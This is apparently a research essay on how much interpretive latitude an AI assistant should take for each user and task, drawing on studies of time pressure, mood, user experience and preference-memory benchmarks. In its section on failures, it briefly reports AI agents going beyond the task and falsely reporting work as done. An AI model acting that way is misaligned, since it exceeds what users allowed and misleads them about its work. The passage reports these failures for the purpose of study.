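Findings about risk-taking depended heavily on how researchers measured it. In the 2017 study, gambling tasks had an average correlation of only 0.06 with self-reports and 0.08 with each other. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures, also found that behavioural tasks gave much less stable results than self-reports. An assistant that infers a user's preferred latitude from one accepted edit may therefore learn something quite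 different from what it would learn by asking.

### What counts as the same task?

A setting for each user-task pair requires a list of tasks, and any list is partly arbitrary. For example, "coding" covers both a developer's payment function and a prototype she plans to throw away. Suppose she wants a latitude of 1 for the first and 8 for the second, and spends equal time on both. The best single value for coding is 4.5, which is 3.5 points off for both.

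Finer categories create the opposite problem. Suppose she makes 600 requests a year. Ten kinds of task would give the assistant about 60 requests in each. If it also separates three levels of stakes, four phases of work and five projects, there are 600 categories, and it has to infer her preference in each from an average of one request.

Task defaults need categories too, but these can be much finer because thousands of users contribute to each one. A company can learn how the developer differs from other people on a particular task only from her own requests. It might therefore have good defaults for 600 categories but enough data to personalise only ten of them for her. An absolute per-user setting avoids this problem but treats the payment function and the prototype alike.

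Real sessions don't divide neatly into types either. Tang, Xu and colleagues found that about 30% of developers' messages expressed more than one intent, such as reporting a bug and asking for a new feature. They sorted the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages into six types, including planning and debugging, but the types overlapped heavily. The best grouping scored 0.07 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, where values near 0 mean that groups overlap. The median session had only three messages, so an assistant has little time to work out what kind of session it is in.

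One piece of work can also pass through several stages. The developer might ask how refunds could work, have the assistant draft the code, and then prepare it for release. The project, the files and the kind of task stay the same, but the latitude she wants may fall from 8 to 1 within an hour. But in the planning sessions that Tang, Xu and colleagues identified, developers asked much the same mix of questions throughout.

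### Task type, stakes, phase or project

There are at least four ways to draw the lines, and each puts together some requests that another would separate.

| Dividing line | What it separates | What it can mix together | How the assistant can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task type | Product names and code | A prototype and a payment system | Usually from the request |
| Stakes | Mistakes that are easy and hard to undo | A user with a plan and one still looking for one | From tests, backups and who is affected, often with some guesswork |
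| Phase | Exploring and carrying out a decision | Releasing a hobby site and releasing payment code | From the wording and recent messages |
| Project | The prototype and the live shop | A payment function and a log message in the same shop | From the folder or repository |

The project a task belongs to is the easiest feature for the assistant to recognise, and mistakes are often about equally serious throughout a project. But a new project has no history, and an old one may include every phase of work. Task type is almost as easy to recognise but is a poorer guide to how serious a mistake would be.

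Stakes and phase are harder to recognise but closer to the reasons people want different latitude. Stakes largely determine *C*, the loss from an unwelcome change. Phase affects *p*, the probability that a change is welcome. While the developer is exploring, her wording is a first attempt and she may be glad to see something else. Once she has decided, the wording records her decision, and departing from it is more likely to be a mistake. This would explain why Copilot's users rejected long suggestions when they knew what to write, and why Li and colleagues' participant wanted no new branches during execution.

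Two levels of stakes and two phases make four categories, so the developer's 600 requests would give the assistant an average of 150 per category. The assistant could also apply these categories to a database migration the first time she asked for one, provided it judged the stakes correctly. Judging the stakes can be difficult even for the user, as in the checkout that Liu and colleagues describe.

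Some preferences won't fit these categories. In the crossed case, Ben wants more latitude for email than for brainstorming, which you wouldn't expect from either the stakes or the phase. The assistant could start with the four broad categories and add a separate email setting for Ben once his corrections to emails form a pattern.

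## Time pressure, mood and changes over time

Ben's corrections to his emails can form a pattern only if he wants roughly the same thing each time, but what people want from an assistant changes. A *fluctuation* is a change that comes from hurry, mood or tiredness and passes with it. *Drift* is a slow, lasting change, as when a user gains experience and comes to trust the assistant more. A *revision* is a sudden, lasting change after a particular event, such as the assistant deleting a file the user needed.

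The assistant should ignore a fluctuation once it is over, follow drift gradually and act on a revision at once. No single rate of learning can do all of this. Suppose an assistant stores a level of 2 for Ana's production fixes and, after each new fix, moves it a fifth of the way towards the level she wanted for that fix. One rushed evening she wants 7, so the stored level rises to 3, and after five ordinary fixes it is still 2.3. If she comes to want 4 for good, five fixes bring the stored level to only 3.3. If a bad change makes her want 0 from then on, the stored level is still 1.6 after her next fix. A faster rate would help in the last two cases but make the assistant overreact to every rushed evening.

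### How people use AI when they are in a hurry

The experiments on time pressure described here measured *reliance*, which is how far people follow an AI system's advice or hand their work over to it. No participants were asked how freely they wanted an assistant to interpret their wording.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with countdown timers and some without. When the recommendation appeared along with the question, people without timers gave the same answer as the AI in 41% of the cases where it had not picked the best medicine, compared with 59% for people with timers.

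The smaller experiment compared each of 159 people with and without a timer, in alternating five-minute blocks. The same measure rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance. One likely reason for the small increase is that people kept hurrying after the timer disappeared. An assistant therefore can't assume that a user goes back to normal as soon as a deadline passes.

People who relied too much on the AI in the first half of either experiment tended to do so in the second half, which suggests a lasting difference between people. But in the smaller experiment, people's behaviour in a first block without a timer did not predict their behaviour in later blocks. That comparison covered only 41 people, so it could have missed a weak relationship. If the result holds, time pressure affects some people much more than others, and an assistant couldn't allow for it by adding the same amount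 to everyone's usual level of reliance.

The evidence closest to latitude comes from programming. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. A language model then used recordings of each developer's screen and keyboard to estimate how many steps the work would have taken without AI and what share of those steps the tools had saved. The average share saved was 45% with one hour and 31% with four.

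The developers in a hurry also used the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of their interactions, against 11.9% for the others. They rejected it less often, and a smaller share of their requests was for help with planning. This suggests that they wanted to give the AI more latitude, but they may have accepted work that they would have corrected with more time. The time limit explains only about 14% of the variance in the scores (a correlation of 0.37). The rest comes from differences among the developers and among the four applications they built, and from error.

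Experts respond to time pressure too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate shown. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Their average reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate), was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Each step up a four-step scale of professional experience, which represents several years of practice, lowered reliance by 0.06, as much as the countdown raised it.

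The experts abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in about 7% of cases, with or without the countdown. But in those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

Other studies suggest the opposite. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to replace their first answer with the AI's when they had more time. Swaroop and colleagues cite similar work in which people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider.

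The order of events may explain much of the disagreement, because accepting the AI's answer is quickest when it comes first, while keeping their own answer is quickest for people who have already given one. But order can't be the whole explanation. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw the software's decision only after deciding for themselves whether two photographs showed the same person, and time pressure still increased their reliance on it. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, so people in the fastest condition had seen less and had more reason to doubt themselves.

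A finished edit is like advice that comes first, while a question or a proposed alternative requires the user to stop and reconsider. A user in a hurry may therefore accept a very free interpretation and ignore a question about it. An assistant that treats both the acceptance and the lack of an answer as signs that the user wants more latitude will probably overestimate how much they want.

### Mood

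The evidence on mood is weaker and less consistent. In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (2011), the psychologist Stephanie Merritt showed people video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then had them screen X-ray images with an automated aid. Happier participants liked and trusted the aid more.

*Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a later dissertation from Merritt's university, used a similar screening aid and tested happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear. The study induced some of these emotions but found no significant relationship between them and either trust in the aid or reliance on it. By contrast, a person's general tendency to trust machines strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid.

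*Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, a driving study, found no overall effect of emotion on a standard questionnaire about trust in automation. Angry drivers agreed less than happy or neutral ones that they would feel a sense of loss without the agent. However, only a couple of questions showed any difference, and some differences will appear by chance when there are many questions.

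The moods in these experiments had nothing to do with the aid. But when a developer is angry because the assistant has just broken the build, the cause of her anger is evidence about what she wants. The assistant can learn from the broken build even if it doesn't recognise that she is angry.

### Adapting to the situation

An assistant can also respond to the situation without working out how the user feels. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a computer game in which a person and a robot sorted books and filed documents together. Four versions of the robot had a fixed level of autonomy. When a problem or a more urgent job came up, one took no initiative, one asked what to do, one suggested an action and waited for approval, and one acted and told the person. A fifth version switched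 between these levels. For example, it fetched a document label if it was confident about which colour the person needed, and otherwise asked.

Fifty people played, ten with each version. Teams with the adaptive robot scored 220 points on average, against 197 to 211 for the fixed versions. None of the differences in score was statistically significant, though the abstract describes the adaptive robot's performance as the best. Groups of ten are too small to reveal a modest benefit. Participants rated the adaptive robot highest for intelligence but found it about as helpful as the robot that always suggested and waited.

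The adaptive robot followed the same rules with everyone, so the experiment tested a situation-dependent default rather than a personal preference. It also showed that busy people are hard to consult. Participants responded to only 27% of the messages from the robot that asked what to do, and said they often missed them while concentrating on their own work.

### Growing experience and trust

The largest body of data on changes over time comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users can approve the agent's actions one by one or let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about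 5% among people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In a large sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

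But the figures compare sessions by the user's experience, and don't follow one person's preferences on one kind of task. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more permissive from the start. Suppose a fifth of new users always auto-approve, the rest never do, and nobody changes. If those who auto-approve are about 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, the share of sessions with auto-approval will still double from 20% to 40%.

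Several other things could contribute to the rise. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have wanted auto-approval all along but taken a while to turn it on. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which could explain some of the extra interruptions. The agent also improved. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

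Even if individual users do become more permissive, auto-approval concerns what the agent may do without approval, not how freely it may interpret instructions. The rise in interruptions would even be consistent with users wanting their instructions followed more literally over time, if experienced users stop the agent when it strays from them.

Experience also grows separately for each kind of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, rates expertise at the specific task rather than the user's general ability. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. In typical novice sessions, each prompt led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 in expert sessions.

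Part of that gap comes from differences in the work. After adjusting for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each of the four steps from novice to expert is associated with about 9% more actions. That compounds to roughly 41% more for experts than for novices, compared with 140% before the adjustment. More actions don't necessarily mean more latitude, because an expert's prompt may spell out more of the work.

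If preferred latitude grows with expertise, a single offset for each user that rises over time will be wrong for new kinds of work. After a year of Python, an engineer might welcome free interpretation there but want to follow every step of a first Rust project. Preferred latitude could also fall with expertise, since the programmers who explored with Copilot wanted more suggestions when they knew less. An assistant should update its estimate only for the kind of work where it has seen a change, and wait for evidence before updating the others.

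### After something goes wrong

A user's trust can also change abruptly. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an agent does a task in a way the user didn't expect. They identified 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts, including going beyond the task and falsely reporting that the work was done. They then asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate five kinds each.

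Participants who had experienced a failure took it less seriously than those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it, by 0.60 points on a five-point scale. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. An assistant that becomes very cautious after one mistake may therefore be overcorrecting.

However, the study doesn't show that failures make people more willing to delegate. People who delegate a lot will encounter more failures, and those who gave up on agents after a bad failure were unlikely to take part. Participants also rated past events from memory or imagined future ones, and nobody measured the same person before and after a failure.

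Users' responses to a failure are more informative. Their most common long-term remedy was to change their instructions (36% of remedies). When the agent had overstepped its authority, they often changed its permissions, and when it had misreported its work, they tended to check more of it themselves. After one such failure, a participant threw away the agent's changes, redid the fix by hand, and began stating the limits of each task. The participant rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Another now tells the agent not to write code until they have agreed on what to build.

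The first of these people set limits for each task and the second set a rule for one phase of work, but neither asked for less latitude everywhere. An assistant could likewise record a narrow rule and the event behind it, such as "don't edit other files when fixing a bug, because an earlier fix changed too much". It could apply the rule from the next request and widen it only if the user objects to similar behaviour elsewhere.

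The assistant should also check whether the user has already solved the problem. If she now ends every request with "change nothing else", that phrase prevents the extra changes. An assistant that also lowers its stored latitude will correct for the same event twice, and will stay too literal if she later drops the phrase because she no longer needs it.

### "Just fix it" at 2 a.m.

Suppose payments at the online shop start failing at 2 a.m. The developer has asked for literal execution on production code, but now she types "just fix it". She seems to want more initiative than usual, and a wrong guess could also do more harm.

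By Horvitz's rule, the assistant had to be 95% sure before making an extra change to her payment code on an ordinary afternoon, when a welcome change was worth 1 to her and an unwelcome one cost her 19. In the outage, suppose that a successful repair is worth 20. The assistant is considering two repairs:

| Possible repair | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed to act | When asking is best |
|---|---|---|---|
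| Go back to yesterday's version of the code | 5 | 20% | From 10% to 60% |
| Run a script that rewrites payment records | 380 | 95% | From 10% to 99.5% |

The confidence needed to act leaves out the option of asking, while the last column includes it and counts a question as a loss of 2 to her. The emergency multiplies both the gain and the loss from running the script by 20, so the confidence needed to run it stays the same. Urgency justifies more latitude only when it raises the gain by a larger factor than the loss. If the assistant is 80% sure of each repair, it should restore yesterday's version immediately but ask before running the script.

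Her wording is ambiguous too. "Just fix it" can mean "do whatever it takes" or "fix it and do nothing else". She may well mean both, and want the assistant to choose the method freely but not improve variable names or error handling. A single higher level of latitude would also allow those improvements.

The assistant has good reasons to follow what she wants at that moment. The system is her responsibility, she knows that customers can't pay, and a deadline is a legitimate reason to want something different. She may have been thinking of routine changes when she asked for literal execution. If the assistant instead follows the preference it thinks she would endorse in the morning, it replaces her instruction with its own prediction. Her judgment in the morning will also depend on luck, since she will probably judge the repair by whether it worked rather than by whether it was sensible.

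On the other hand, people under time pressure seem to be worse at catching an AI system's mistakes, so her approval at 2 a.m. is weaker evidence that a fix is sound than the same approval at noon. High stakes may not make her more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants tended to defer more to incorrect AI advice when the stakes were higher, although this was a trend rather than a firm result. The obvious fix for failing payments might be to retry them automatically, but in Liu and colleagues' example that charges customers twice, and she would have to deal with those customers the next day. If she has a rule that nobody changes payment records without a second check, she may have made it for nights like this one.

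People don't always want an AI to take more initiative in a crisis. Salikutluk and colleagues cite interviews about responding to cyberattacks, in which people preferred more control and less AI autonomy when the stakes were high.

The best guide is the rule she would have chosen in advance for outages, knowing only what she knew at 2 a.m. She would probably let the assistant read logs, restart a service or restore yesterday's version without asking, but would want to approve anything she couldn't undo. If she has never stated such a rule, the assistant can infer most of it from how easily she could reverse each action. It should follow what she wants in the moment for actions she can undo, and her usual caution for those she can't.

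Any question to the developer should be short enough to answer with a yes or no, since she may ignore a longer one. Some users might benefit from a slightly longer pause. In an exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues, hurried participants who tended to rely too much on the AI raised their accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% when they had to answer before seeing its recommendation. Similarly, the assistant could ask the developer what changed last before offering its own diagnosis.

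Once the outage is over, the assistant should tell her what it did and leave her stored preference for production code unchanged. If the same pattern appears on similar nights, the assistant can store it separately as specific to outages.

### What it costs to detect a mood

The assistant can do all this from the failed payments, the recent release and her words, without knowing how she feels. Trying to detect hurry or frustration on every request would add errors. Suppose users are in a hurry on 5% of requests, and a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the others. Only about 30% of its flags would be correct, because unhurried requests are so much more common. An assistant that took more latitude after every flag would usually be doing so with someone who wasn't in a hurry.

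People may also object to software that monitors their feelings, especially if their employer can see the results. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, safety means protecting life and health, so an outage at an online shop would not qualify.

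Whether the ban covers an assistant depends on the data it uses. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes measurements of a person's body or behaviour. The article containing the ban doesn't repeat this condition, but the Commission's guidelines apply it there too. Under the guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotions from facial expressions or the way someone types, but not from the content of written text. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

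On this reading, a workplace assistant may infer from the words "just fix it" that the developer is frustrated, but not from her typing rhythm or tone of voice. The ban doesn't cover an assistant that only estimates whether she is rushed or tired, because hurry isn't an emotion and, under the Act's introductory text, neither are physical states such as fatigue. EU data protection law still applies to whatever the assistant records about her, including a note that she was frustrated at 2 a.m.

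## Learning a user's preference separately for each task

An assistant that stores a separate level of latitude for each user-task pair has to learn that level from the user's requests, including some made in a hurry or a bad mood. After only a few requests, the stored level may be further from what the user wants than the task default plus the user's offset. A separate level is worth having only once the assistant has seen enough requests.

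### How many observations a pair needs

Suppose an assistant knows the task defaults and Ben's offset, but not how far his lasting preference for brainstorming differs from the brainstorming default plus that offset. Let *G* be the variance of such differences across users and tasks, or the user-by-task interaction variance. Let *E* be the occasion variance, which is the variance in the latitude a user wants on single requests around their lasting level for that kind of task.

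If the assistant ignores the pair and uses the default plus the offset, its expected squared error is *G*. If it relies only on Ben's own brainstorms and averages the levels he wanted in *n* of them, the passing influences partly cancel out and its error is *E/n*. The pair's own average is therefore better when

*n > E/G*

In the crossed case, *G* is 2. Suppose *E* is 6, so that the level a user wants typically differs from their lasting level by about 2.4 points. The break-even point is then three observations. After a single brainstorm, Ben's own average has an expected error of 6, three times the error of storing nothing about the pair.

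The assistant can also blend the two estimates, which is *partial pooling*. It starts from the default plus the offset and moves part of the way towards the pair's own average. The best fraction to move is

*w = G/(G + E/n)*

and the expected error falls to *G* × (1 − *w*).

| Observations of the pair | Error using default plus offset | Error using the pair's own average | Weight on the pair's own average | Error after blending |
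|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

At the break-even point, blending halves the error from 2 to 1. In the crossed case, the default plus the offset gives Ben 8 for brainstorming, but he wants 6. If he is rushed in his first session and wants only 3, an assistant that stores his own average sets his latitude to 3. Partial pooling moves a quarter of the way from 8 to 3 and sets it to 6.75.

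*E* includes the assistant's misreadings as well as the user's hurry and mood. The assistant seldom learns exactly how much latitude a user wanted, and usually has to infer it from an accepted edit or a deleted paragraph. A plain statement such as "when we brainstorm, ignore my word limits" is much less noisy. If such statements have an *E* of 1, the break-even point is half an observation, so one statement justifies storing a value. But if *G* is only 0.3, an *E* of 6 puts the break-even point at 20 observations. Nobody has measured either variance for latitude.

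Partial pooling gives the smallest average error across users, but it adapts slowly to unusual ones. In the earlier example of 100 users, the interaction variance was only 0.47, and the two novelists wanted a level of 9 for production fixes when the default was about 3. With an *E* of 6, the weight on a novelist's own average after three fixes is 0.19, so an average of 9 raises the assistant's level only to about 4.2.

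The assistant could do much better if it knew that most users want about 3 and a few want about 9, rather than only that the variance is small. If occasion effects follow a bell curve, three fixes averaging 9 are about 8,000 times as likely from a novelist as from anyone else. Only two users in 100 are novelists, but the assistant would still be over 99% sure that it had found one.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested a method that learns from earlier users. Each student asked 24 questions and, for each one, chose between answers in two of six teaching styles, such as proofs or worked examples. The method learned from completed sessions what kinds of student to expect, then adjusted to each new student's choices. Compared with showing two styles at random, it removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from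 showing students answers they liked less. Fitting each student's preferences in hindsight removed a little less than twice as much.

The method describes each student with seven numbers, which give a general liking for each style and a weight on a shared score of how well a style suits the question. The system can therefore give a student proofs for one question and numbered steps for another without storing a value for every kind of question. But language models played the students, so the results show that the method can work when preferences have this structure, not that real students' preferences have it.

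### A user with twenty kinds of task

Perhaps one in ten of the developer's 600 requests a year gives a clear sign of how much latitude she wants, which makes 60 observations. If these fall evenly across twenty kinds of task, each user-task pair takes a whole year to reach the break-even point of three, and by then some of the early observations may be out of date.

Most people probably do a few kinds of task often and the rest rarely. Suppose the 60 observations include 30 production fixes, 12 emails and 6 brainstorms. Another 12 kinds of task come up once each, and five don't come up at all. If her future requests follow the same pattern, these are the expected errors per request:

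| What the assistant uses | Error if tasks are evenly divided | Error if a few tasks dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults plus her offset | 2 | 2 |
| Her own average for every kind of task she has done | 2 | 1.5 |
| Her own average only for pairs past the break-even point | 2 | 0.7 |
| Partial pooling | 1 | 0.54 |

In the uneven case, three stored values reduce the error to 0.7, which is most of the reduction that partial pooling achieves. A simple product could therefore keep separate levels for the few tasks a user does frequently and use defaults plus an offset for the rest. But some rare tasks are also the riskiest. A developer who migrates a database once a year will never give the assistant enough evidence to learn her level for migrations, so the default for migrations has to be cautious.

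These figures assume that the assistant already knows her offset, which takes a different mix of evidence to learn. With one observation from each of the twenty kinds of task, the expected error in the offset is (*G* + *E*)/20, or 0.4. With twenty observations of production fixes, it is *G* + *E*/20, or 2.3, because averaging doesn't remove whatever is peculiar to her production fixes. In the crossed case, the variance between people is only 1, so an assistant that has seen only production fixes would estimate her offset more accurately by assuming it was zero.

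### How much of a preference should carry over

The same arithmetic shows how to limit spillover. Suppose an assistant has seen Ben write nothing but emails, where he wants 9 and the default is 7. It has to decide how much of those two extra points to apply to his other tasks. If *P* is the variance of the person effects, the best share to carry over is

*P/(P + G + E/n)*

In the crossed case, *P* is 1 and *G* is 2. With three emails and an *E* of 6, the share is one fifth. With hundreds of emails, it rises only to about one third, because we can't tell from emails alone whether Ben likes initiative in general or only in email. In the parallel case, where *G* is 0, the share approaches one as the number of emails grows.

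Applying the full two extra points would make Ben's production fixes exactly right, at 6, but his brainstorming three points too free, at 9. The squared errors add up to 9, compared with 5 if the assistant carries nothing over and about 4.6 if it carries over a third. Across many users with these variances, carrying everything over from one well-known task gives an average squared error of 4 on a new task, while using the task default alone gives 3. Carrying everything over is better than using the default alone only if *G* is smaller than *P*.

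An assistant that records only "this user likes initiative" applies that preference in full to every task. To apply only part of it to a new task, the assistant needs to know which task the evidence came from, how many observations there were, and how far they departed from the default.

### Assistants that remember a preference but lose its context

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the memory systems of current assistants keep this kind of information. Its benchmark, MemPABench, indexes each preference by user, context, attribute and time. It covers four simulated users, two contexts (work and personal life) and 14 attributes of how an assistant behaves, such as how much detail it gives and how much it does without approval. Each user therefore has 28 preferences, five of which change during the test.

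The attribute closest to latitude is "task expansion". At its low setting, the assistant acts only on what the user named and mentions at most one related concern. At its high setting, the assistant also does at least one thing the user didn't name and labels it as an addition. With no memory of the user, the four language models in the study chose the low setting in 83% to 100% of cases.

Each user has 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months. In 94 of them, the user asks for help with a task and reacts to how the assistant handles it, without naming the preference. In the other five, something the assistant did has a bad consequence and the user changes their mind about one preference. Each lasting preference comes up in three sessions. After the last session, the researchers test all 28 preferences in new tasks and count a choice as correct if the assistant picks exactly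 the setting the user wants.

They compared four kinds of memory. In *file memory*, a language model condenses old conversations into a text file, and the assistant reads the whole file on every request. The other three search a store for entries related to the user's latest message. One of them stores raw messages, and the other two, the products Mem0 and MemOS, process conversations into memories before storing them.

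| Memory | Correct setting | Correct in both contexts, where they differ | One context's setting carried into the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 26.9% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 7.4% |

Choosing at random would be right 45.2% of the time. Only file memory clearly improved on having no memory, by 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6). But it also made spillover more than four times as common, an increase of 20.8 points (10.2 to 31.9) that is unlikely to be chance. The rate of getting both contexts right fell from 21.8% to 14.4%, but this is less certain because the interval runs from a fall of 17.1 points to a rise of 1.4.

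File memory was better at keeping up with changes. When a preference changed, the setting was correct both before and after in 25.4% of cases with file memory, compared with 11.2% without memory. An assistant can therefore get better at keeping up with a user's changing preferences without getting better at telling their work from their personal life.

The assistants also did worse on preferences about actions, such as whether to ask before doing something, than on preferences about how a reply should read. With file memory, they chose correctly 54.3% of the time for actions and 62.9% for wording. Latitude is partly about actions, so a benchmark that tested only tone and length would probably overstate how well assistants learn it.

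### Where the memory fails

A lack of evidence doesn't explain these results. Two people read a sample of 112 sessions and judged that in 99.3% of them, a reader could tell from the visible conversation which setting the user wanted. The simulated users also have no moods or deadlines that change what they want, so three sessions gave the assistant more information than three requests from a real person would.

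The models could follow a preference once they had it. When Li and colleagues replaced the memory with the correct setting and its definition, the models chose correctly in both contexts 99.5% of the time. The failure therefore lies in what the memory system records from the user's reaction and what it supplies for the assistant's next decision.

File memory and the search-based systems failed in different ways. The search-based systems gave the assistant a relevant preference before only 7 of 334 sampled choices. In two cases traced in full, all three search-based systems had stored the preference but none retrieved it. They searched for entries similar to the user's latest message, so they tended to return old tasks and events rather than the user's reactions to the assistant's behavior.

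File memory supplied a relevant preference in 54% of cases, but often with the wrong scope. In a personal session, one user asked the assistant to deal with one task at a time, and the file recorded this under a general heading. When the user later objected to this behaviour at work, the file recorded the objection only as an exception for closely related items. In a later work session, the user wanted all their topics handled together, but three of the four models took them one at a time in every run. Labelling the original entry "personal" would have separated the two rules.

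The 99.5% result doesn't prove that labels would be enough, though. In that condition, the models received only the setting that applied to the current request, so they never had to choose between one entry for work and another for personal life. A useful follow-up would be to give them both entries with correct labels and measure how often they pick the right one.

Choosing the right setting also doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. In one test, a user wanted a single recommendation for a desk lamp, with no alternatives. The model selected the correct setting, but justified its recommendation by comparing the lamp point by point with another one. When models chose the correct setting, only 60% of their replies were satisfactory for the five settings hardest for models to carry out, compared with 95% for the others. Similarly, an assistant might store "literal execution for payment code",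 retrieve it at the right moment and still tidy the variable names.

### What television characters can't show

The settings differed between work and personal life for 18 of the 56 combinations of user and attribute (32%). This is not a sound estimate of how often real people's preferences differ, because Li and colleagues based two of their users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and two on characters from the American version of *The Office*. Scriptwriters invented those characters to be funny and easy to tell apart, and the scripts show them talking to other people rather than to an assistant.

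The researchers also set 25 of the 112 preferences themselves. A language model proposed settings from the scripts, and the researchers confirmed 53 of them with high confidence. They kept another 34 after reviewing the rest.

Even with real users, a shared default for each context might explain many of these differences. MemPABench doesn't compare its four users with what most people want, so it can't separate the differences between contexts that most people share from those specific to one user. The benchmark is better evidence about memory systems than about people. If a system can't keep two clearly different preferences apart for a fictional character, it will probably struggle with a real person's vaguer preferences.

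### Other tests of preferences that depend on context

Other benchmarks that seem to test the same ability differ in what makes an answer correct.

| Benchmark | What the correct behaviour depends on | Where the assistant finds the preference |
|---|---|---|
| MemPABench | User, context, attribute and time | The user's reactions over months |
| BenchPreS | The preference, the recipient and the task | A list in the assistant's memory |
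| PrefIx | The user's one assigned preference | The user's behaviour during the task |
| CUPID | User and context | Earlier conversations |

In BenchPreS, the test with letters to loan officers and tax agents, the correct answer is the same for every user who holds a given preference. Emojis are wrong in a letter to a tax agent, whoever sends it. To ensure this, Yoon and colleagues dropped any case on which their three annotators disagreed, and also contexts where the answer depends on the relationship, such as a letter to a former partner. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can apply the shared rules for a task, which it could do well without learning how one user's preferences vary between tasks.

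Its results still help explain spillover. Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.69% of the preferences that suited the letter, barely more than its rate for unsuitable ones. Letting models reason before answering made them apply more preferences of both kinds. When the leading models were told to use only preferences that suited the task, their rate of applying suitable ones fell by at most four percentage points. Checking each entry against the request therefore loses few suitable preferences, at least when the rules are as clear as they are for formal letters.

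*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark by the team behind MemPABench, defines 31 settings for 14 attributes, such as how often an agent asks for confirmation. Each simulated user has one of these settings and shows it through their behaviour. Agents that took the preference into account scored 7.6% higher on average for user experience. But the benchmark can't measure spillover, because each user has only one preference and the context never changes, so an agent could apply that preference to everything without lowering its score.

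CUPID can test whether a model finds the relevant earlier conversations, but not whether task defaults shared across users would have worked nearly as well. A benchmark for comparing ways of storing latitude would need real users with overlapping tasks. It would have to score the task defaults alone, the defaults plus an offset for each user, and a separate value for each user-task pair.

### Shared knowledge before personal knowledge

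In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared shared and individual learning for a proactive assistant, one that makes suggestions unprompted. They used language models to simulate a week in the lives of 1,000 people and their reactions to the assistant's suggestions, then trained a small model on about 100,000 of the resulting examples. The assistant then adapted to each simulated user based on their feedback.

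One measure was how often the assistant's decision to speak or stay silent matched what the user wanted. The untrained model scored 0.140, shared training raised this to 0.817, and individual adaptation raised it to 0.875. This last improvement wasn't statistically significant in the researchers' wider analysis. Most of what the assistant needed to learn was therefore common to many users.

However, the comparison probably exaggerates the value of shared training. The untrained model was wrong 86% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, so almost any sensible rule about interruptions would have helped. The trained assistant also scored 0.875 with users played by the model that had generated its training data, but only 0.404 and 0.546 with users played by two other models.

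Xuan and colleagues also showed pairs of replies to 34 real people, who preferred the one from the personalised assistant in 62% of comparisons. But that reply was tailored to an invented persona rather than to the person judging it, so the result is better evidence that the replies were generally appropriate than that they fit the individual. The assistant could also carry a preference from one task into another, because it keeps one adjustment per user for each of five aspects of its behaviour, such as timing, and none for particular activities. If a user rejects a suggestion while cooking, any resulting change to timing also applies at work.

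### Predicting permissions from a few decisions

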